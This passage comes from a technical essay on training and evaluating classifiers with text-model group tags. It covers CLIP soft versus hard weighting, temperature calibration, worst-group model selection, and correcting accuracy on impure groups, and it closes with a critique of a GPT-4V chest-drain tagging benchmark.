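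Weighting by tag probability assumes that images with the same tag score have the same average loss, whatever their true background. That is plausible for a lake photograph that shows mostly trees, because the classifier and the tagger both respond to the trees. It is less plausible when CLIP misses an obvious forest because the waterbird pulls the score toward water. If the classifier still reacts to the forest, waterbirds on land have a higher loss than waterbirds on water with the same score. The covariance between loss and land background is then positive, and soft weights understate the land group's loss. Chen and colleagues found errors of this kind in about 17 million US mortgage applications, where soft weights understated the racial gaps in approval and hard assignment overstated them.

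One remedy predates PG-DRO, which Ghosal and Li believed was the first method to replace hard groups with probabilities. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained classifiers with soft group assignments in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020), and their weights can depend on whether the classifier gets an example right. Take the 65 waterbirds that CLIP tags as on land, of which 47 truly are, and suppose a classifier gets 13 of the 65 wrong. Counting each image as 72% on land puts the error rate for the true members at 20%, but if all 13 mistakes are among the 47, the rate is 28%. Wang and colleagues train against the worst case that fits the tags' purity, which they estimate from a small set labeled with both true and noisy groups. They use this to enforce fairness constraints and don't test it with group DRO.

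### Temperature and leakage

Soft weights also make training depend on the softmax temperature, which does not affect hard tags. For the photograph with a land probability of 0.88 at $T = 0.01$, raising $T$ to 0.05 lowers that probability to 0.60, so its weight toward water would rise from 0.12 to 0.40.

Small probabilities on common images cause more trouble. If each of the 1,057 training waterbirds on water has a land probability of 5%, they add about 53 effective images to the waterbirds-on-land group, which has 56 true members. At $T = 0.01$, a land probability of 5% corresponds to a margin of 0.029 in favor of water, and hard tagging would count such an image entirely as water.

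If the waterbirds actually on land each have a land probability of 95%, about half of the land group's weight comes from waterbirds on water. With losses of 0.70 on land and 0.10 on water, the group's average loss falls to 0.40. Its effective size rises to 106, so at $C = 2$ the adjustment falls from 0.27 to 0.19. Balancing the two groups would raise the share of land among waterbirds to only 25%, compared with 37% for CLIP's hard tags. To keep purity at 90%, the average land probability of the waterbirds on water would have to be below about 0.6%.

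The invented waterbirds from the section on thresholds, whose margins average +0.02 on land and −0.02 on water, show the effect of temperature.

| Weights | Effective images from land (of 56) | From water | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, $T = 0.05$ | 33 | 425 | 7% |
| Soft, $T = 0.01$ | 47 | 164 | 22% |
| Soft, $T = 0.0025$ | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Soft, $T = 0.0025$, centered on a margin of 0.0073 | 49 | 7 | 88% |
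| Hard, threshold 0 | 55 | 24 | 69% |
| Hard, threshold 0.0073 | 50 | 3 | 94% |

At $T = 0.05$ the soft group is 7% land, barely above the 5% among all waterbirds, so it gives group DRO almost no information about the background. Even CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 does much worse here than assigning each image to its closest prompt. Real margins may be further apart, which would reduce the leakage.

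Ghosal and Li's paper gives neither the temperature nor the size of the CLIP encoder, so nobody can reproduce its soft weights from the text alone. The temperature can't have been very high, because at $T = 1$ even a margin of 0.1 gives a probability of only 0.52. The two groups in each class would then be nearly identical, and PG-DRO would be unlikely to reach 89.4%.

### Calibrating on a labelled sample

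Probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the images with a land probability of 0.8 are on land. Temperature scaling, as described in *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), chooses the temperature that makes the true labels of a validation set most likely. For tags, this means minimizing

$$-\sum_i \left[a_i \ln p_i + (1-a_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if a person labelled image $i$ as land and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is its land probability. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while the tags themselves stay the same.

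Calibrating the tag probabilities may take few labels. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested 35 models and found that fewer than 100 examples were enough for calibration. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* found that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated, but that a temperature learned once for a given CLIP model also works on other datasets and prompts.

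The right temperature depends on the model. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, learns to score each image-text pair separately rather than relative to other texts. According to *Language as a Label* (2025), this makes its scores flatter, and a temperature that suits CLIP-type models leaves it miscalibrated. For zero-shot CLIP, *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that halving the temperature improved calibration on two standard image datasets, while raising it soon made the model underconfident. In the table above, a temperature of 0.01 is also too high.

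All of these studies calibrate class predictions. For group weights, a temperature alone isn't enough, because it can't correct for a prompt that fits every image better or for the rarity of land among waterbirds. Fitting a center $m_0$ as well as a temperature takes care of both:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{m - m_0}{T}$$

This is logistic regression on the margin and, like the threshold, it needs a separate fit for each class. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) makes a related point about a fairness measure that compares groups within each class. Estimates of that measure can stay wrong however much data there is if they use the probability of group membership given the features alone, so the paper conditions on the label as well.

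In the invented example, the correct fit for waterbirds is $T = 0.0025$ and $m_0 = 0.0073$. The center $m_0$ equals the Gaussian mixture's threshold because both mark the point where the two backgrounds are equally likely.

The balanced Waterbirds validation set would give the wrong center, just as it gives the wrong threshold. Fitting on it would give $T = 0.0025$ and a center of zero, and 36 effective images would leak from water. Adding $\ln(56/1057) = -2.9$ to the log odds of every waterbird corrects this. In practice, the two counts would be estimated from an audit of the training set. If the labelled images instead come from the training set, with images near the boundary oversampled, each should be weighted in the fit by the inverse of its selection probability.

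The labels used for calibration don't have to be perfect. *SpurCon* (2026), a training method for medical images, estimates the spurious attribute of every image from 10 annotated images per group. Errors in those annotations did less damage than errors in the estimates for the whole dataset, and the method still beat its baseline when 20% of the annotations were wrong. SpurCon doesn't fit probabilities, so this is only indirect support for calibrating on a small, slightly noisy sample.

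A simple check is to add up the land probabilities of all the waterbirds. In the example, they sum to 211 at CLIP's usual temperature, but an audit would suggest that only about 56 waterbirds are on land. Most of the land group's weight must therefore come from waterbirds that are not on land.

To be useful as weights, the probabilities must also separate images with land backgrounds from those with water backgrounds, not just add up to the right total. Giving every waterbird a land probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated and adds up to 56, but the resulting group is no different from a random sample of waterbirds.

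### Soft weights or a threshold

Even calibrated soft weights put more weight in the wrong group than the best threshold does. An image with land probability $p$ contributes $2p(1-p)$ of misplaced weight on average with soft weights, and the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ with a hard tag. At $p = 0.9$, these are 0.18 for soft weights and 0.10 for a hard tag. In the example, the calibrated soft weights misplace about 14 effective images and the best threshold misplaces 9.

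Soft weights can still be better if many images show both attribute values, since neither hard tag is then correct. They also keep uncertain members of a rare group, which would be lost if uncertain images were discarded. They are most likely to help when the rare group isn't tiny compared with the common one in its class, and clear images of the common value in the calibration sample have probabilities very close to zero for the rare value.

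A threshold is safer than soft weights for a group like the 56 waterbirds on land if the group's probabilities add up to far more than its estimated size, or if people easily agree on the images that confuse CLIP. When people do agree, better prompts or hand labels for those images will help more than splitting their weight between groups.

Neither option deals with wrong class labels, since PG-DRO still divides an image's membership only among the groups within its labelled class. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that ordinary group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds when 30% of the labels were wrong. Soft membership also doesn't address the shortage of images in rare groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses this by training against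 small shifts in each group's data, in case the available examples don't represent the group well.

Without any labelled images for calibration, the closest prompt is the safer default, because its tags are the same at every temperature.

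## Selecting and testing the classifier when true groups are unknown

Tags replace human annotation of the training images, but the validation images may still need group labels. Researchers usually choose the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point that give the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation images, and computing that accuracy requires knowing each image's group.

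Selecting a classifier by average accuracy doesn't require known groups, but the selected classifier can do badly on some of them. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) ran group DRO on CelebA with groups inferred by clustering and reported results for four combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. The combination with the best average accuracy on validation images (94.6%) scored 53.5% in its worst inferred group. Another combination averaged 93.2% and scored 86.0% in its worst inferred group.

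The stopping point matters too. JTT's published 81.1% on CelebA's worst group came from a model that Liu and colleagues stopped early, using validation group labels to choose the moment. Without early stopping, Roburin and colleagues got 56.0%. (They also ran JTT's second stage with group DRO, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference.)

Methods that train without group labels have often still used them to select the classifier. JTT explicitly tunes on group labels. EIIL and the clustering method of Sohoni and colleagues reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues had found with true validation groups.

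Tuning may not require many group labels, though. JTT uses them only for tuning, and Ghosal and Li list its results with smaller labelled validation sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with all 1,199 validation images, 86.9% with a tenth of them and 76.0% with a twentieth, or about 60 images, of which only about seven would be waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was still enough for a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%.

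### Labels behind the published results

Of the four main studies that trained on text-based tags, only one says which groups it used for selection.

| Study | What the paper says about tuning | Groups used for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and Li | up to 54 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and adjustment $C$ | not stated whether true or tagged |
| Kim and colleagues | eight combinations on Waterbirds, one on CelebA, and the stopping epoch | not stated whether true or tagged |
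| Setlur and colleagues | nothing | not stated |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed learning rate and 50 epochs | CLIP's tags |

Ghosal and Li list their CLIP version as using no group labels, yet they select models by validation worst-group accuracy. Both can be true only if tags also defined the validation groups. Kim and colleagues report test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, they tried eight settings for up to 300 epochs each, so they chose among as many as 2,400 versions of the classifier. Their single CelebA setting has the same learning rate and weight penalty that Sagawa and colleagues had found for group DRO with true groups, so it may depend indirectly on group annotations.

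Jiang and colleagues list their method as using no group annotation for training or validation. When they replaced CLIP's tags with the true attribute, they did so in both sets at once. The resulting 0.6-point gain on Waterbirds therefore combines the effects on training and selection, and we can't tell how much came from selection alone.

### Selecting with inferred groups

Roburin and colleagues' own method, GramClust, comes closest to a direct test, and it uses no text. A network trained for one pass on the class labels turns each image into a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly the network's feature channels respond together and therefore captures texture and color more than shape. K-means then sorts the training images into two clusters, and each combination of cluster and class is a group for group DRO. To select the classifier, GramClust assigns each validation image to one of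 the clusters found on the training set.

Roburin and colleagues compared this with settings chosen using true validation groups. The table gives accuracy on the test set's true worst group. For COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto scenes, it gives accuracy on test images with random backgrounds instead.

| Dataset | Settings chosen with true groups | Settings chosen with clusters |
|---|---|---|
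| Waterbirds | 85.3% ± 1.1 | 85.3% ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 77.9% ± 2.2 | 80.3% ± 1.9 |
| COCO-on-Places | 72.4% ± 0.4 | 73.2% ± 0.3 |

Selecting with clusters did not hurt performance on any of the three datasets, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. On Waterbirds, both searches ended at the same learning rate and penalty, so the two results describe the same classifier. On CelebA, the settings in the middle column are the ones Sagawa and colleagues chose for group DRO with true training groups, and nobody retuned them for GramClust's clusters. A search that used true validation groups and GramClust's own training might have done better than either column. The 2.4-point difference on CelebA could also be due to chance, given five runs.

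Waterbirds is also an easy case because its validation set is balanced, with 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water. If CLIP's error rates on the training set also held there, 98% of the validation images it placed in the "waterbird on land" group would belong there, compared with 72% in training. Someone with a new dataset would probably hold out part of the training images instead. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 11 waterbirds on land. CLIP would correctly tag about nine of them and mistakenly add about four waterbirds on water, so each of the 13 images would change the group's measured accuracy by nearly eight points.

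### How impure groups distort a score

A tagged group's accuracy is a mixture. Let $P_1$ be the purity of the group tagged "waterbird on land", $a$ the classifier's accuracy on its true members and $b$ its accuracy on the intruders from water. The measured accuracy is

$$A_1 = P_1\,a + (1-P_1)\,b$$

Suppose purity is 72%, and the classifier correctly classifies 60% of the group's true members and 98% of the examples wrongly assigned to it. Then $A_1 = 0.72 \times 0.60 + 0.28 \times 0.98 \approx 0.71$, so the measured accuracy is about 71% even though the accuracy on true members is 60%.

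The distortion can be undone if an audit has measured the purity of both tagged groups in the class. The group tagged "waterbird on water", with purity $P_2$, gives a second equation, $A_2 = (1-P_2)\,a + P_2\,b$, and solving the pair gives

$$a = \frac{P_2 A_1 - (1-P_1)\,A_2}{P_1+P_2-1}$$

With $P_2 = 0.99$, the second group's measured accuracy is 97.6%, and the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 60% for the first group. The precision of this estimate depends on the audit. If the 72% purity came from 100 hand-labelled images, its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 80%, and the corrected accuracy could be from 54% to 64%. This range doesn't include the chance error in $A_1$.

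Subtracting the two equations shows what happens to the gap between the groups:

$$A_2 - A_1 = (P_1+P_2-1)(b-a)$$

Here a true gap of 38 points appears as 27. A tagged test set therefore tends to make an ordinary classifier look more robust than it is and the gain from robust training look smaller.

Tagging errors affect selection less than testing, because selection only needs to rank the candidates correctly. If every candidate has the same accuracy on the common group, $A_1$ rises whenever $a$ does, and the best candidate still ranks first. The ranking can be wrong when one candidate is better on true members and another is better on intruders. At 72% purity, one point of accuracy on true members raises the score as much as 2.6 points on intruders. A second classifier that gets 66% of the true members and 80% of the intruders right would score 69.9%. Selection would reject it in favor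 of the first classifier, which scores 70.6%, even though the second is six points more accurate on true members. Below 50% purity, accuracy on intruders affects the score more than accuracy on true members does.

### When both models fail on the same images

The correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on intruders as on other waterbirds on water, and as accurate on the members CLIP missed as on those it found. Either assumption may be false. For example, a lake photograph that shows mostly trees may mislead both CLIP and the classifier.

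The next table keeps accuracy on true members at 60% and purity at 72%, and varies only the accuracy on intruders. The correction always uses 98% for that accuracy, which is the overall accuracy on waterbirds on water.

| Accuracy on intruders | Measured score | "Corrected" score |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 71% | 60% |
| 80% | 66% | 53% |
| 60% | 60% | 45% |

In the last row the raw score was right, and correcting it introduced an error of 15 points.

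Missed members cause a different error, which the purity of the tagged group does not measure. CLIP misses nine of the 56 training waterbirds on land. If a classifier got 60% of the other 47 right but only 30% of those nine, its accuracy on the whole group would be 55%. This could happen if the missed images show small or blurred birds in unclear scenes, which are hard for both models. The classifier could also do better on the missed images than on the rest, if CLIP missed the forest because the waterbird was so prominent.

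The extreme case is to define the "rare group" as the test images that an ERM model gets wrong. That model then scores 0% on the group by definition, and almost any other model looks like an improvement.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. In the mortgage data of Chen and colleagues, hard assignment overstated the gaps between groups, whereas the formula above predicts that independent errors would understate them.

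An auditor can avoid most of this by labelling test images and checking the classifier on them. This measures accuracy separately on true members and on intruders, with no assumption about either. If the classifier is much less accurate on intruders than on the rest of their true group, the auditor should not use the formula for the unlabelled images.

### Chest drains tagged by GPT-4V

Setlur and colleagues had no true group labels for their chest X-rays, which come from the public collection ChestX-ray14. The classifier predicts pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air in the chest cavity. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. Such a classifier helps least with untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Earlier work had described this correlation between the tube and pneumothorax.

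GPT-4V tagged the 2,400 images using a much longer prompt than any written for CLIP. The model was instructed to look for any tubes and describe where they are before deciding whether the patient has a chest drainage tube. The prompt lists the tube's other names and describes how doctors insert it through the fourth space between the ribs, toward the side of the chest, pointing upward to drain air or downward to drain fluid. The model also had to examine both lungs and write out its reasoning before answering yes or no. The prompt begins and ends with a note that the answer is not for medical diagnosis, presumably to keep the model from refusing.

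All the classifiers in the comparison were scored on the groups defined by GPT-4V's tags. Setlur and colleagues trained a classifier with ERM on features from MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images.

| Method | Worst tagged group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.79% | 76.10% |
| JTT | 56.52% | 77.53% |
| EIIL | 56.62% | 79.45% |
| Contrastive adapters | 60.15% | 78.11% |
| Group DRO on GPT-4V's tags | 68.55% | 76.73% |

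The table has no row for true groups. The validation images had only GPT-4V's tags, so any selection by worst-group accuracy must have used them too. GPT-4V may therefore have defined the groups for training, selection and the final score. Only the last method in the table trained on those groups, which gives it an advantage unrelated to drains. If GPT-4V makes the same kind of mistake throughout the dataset, a classifier trained on its groups can do well on them without doing equally well on the true groups.

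Training on the tags raised the classifier's lowest group accuracy on new images by almost 17 points without lowering its average accuracy. This gain would be unlikely if the tags had no stable relation to the images or the label.

The 24-point gap between the worst group and the average doesn't show that the ERM classifier relied on drains, because differences between the classes alone can produce such a gap. Suppose ERM correctly classified 52% of the images with a collapsed lung and 85% of the others, whether or not there was a drain. If 27% of the images showed a collapsed lung, the average would be 76%, and random tags would produce nearly the same worst-group score. The informative comparison is between collapsed-lung patients with a drain and those without, but the paper reports neither this comparison nor the sizes of the four groups.

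The prompt states that drains treat pneumothorax, so GPT-4V may also sometimes answer yes because the image shows a collapsed lung. It would then put patients with an obvious collapse and no drain in the "drain" group. The pneumothorax patients left in the "no drain" group would be the subtle cases, and any classifier would do worse on them, even one that ignored drains.

A simple control would test part of this. One could shuffle the tags among the training images of each class, rerun group DRO and score the result on the original tagged groups. If that score also came close to 68.55%, the gain would have come from balancing the classes. Checking whether the classifier still relies on the tube would require true labels. At half a minute per image, a radiologist could label 600 test images in five hours.

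Setlur and colleagues released the tagged images as a benchmark. Until someone checks the tags, a method can score higher on the benchmark by reproducing GPT-4V's tagging errors.

### A test set with human labels

At a minimum, results obtained with tags should be evaluated on a test set whose groups a person has labelled. The set can be small overall, but it needs enough images from the rare groups. At an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points with 100 images in the group and 3 points with 400. A margin of 2 points requires about 860 images, more than the rare groups of most real datasets contain.

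Tags can help find these images. If 72% of the images in a tagged group are true members, the annotator can find 100 members by labelling about 139 images. But a test set built only from the tagged group would leave out the members CLIP misses. If CLIP found 84% of all members, and the classifier got 85% of those right but only 60% of the missed ones, the test set would show an accuracy of 85% instead of the true 81%. The annotator should therefore also label images on the other side of the threshold, especially those near it. If the annotator labels only a sample of them, each sampled image should be weighted by the number of images it represents.

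The true group labels used for the test should not be used earlier to choose prompts, thresholds, the softmax temperature, the learning rate or the stopping point. A score on true groups becomes too optimistic once it has been used to choose between versions of the classifier. With 133 validation images in the worst group and an accuracy near 85%, chance alone moves the score by about 3 points, so the best score among 2,400 versions will usually be inflated by luck.

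If the budget covers more group labels than the test set needs, a separate set of about a hundred labeled examples can be used to select the classifier, which was enough for JTT on Waterbirds. Otherwise, the labels should go to the test set, and the classifier can be selected using the tags. A score computed on tagged groups that mix the true groups gives the wrong accuracy, but it often still ranks classifiers correctly.

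The published result should include the accuracy on each true group, the number of images used to compute it, and which labels were used for tuning. The ERM baseline should be tuned by the same rule. Otherwise, part of the reported gain may come from tuning only one of the two classifiers.
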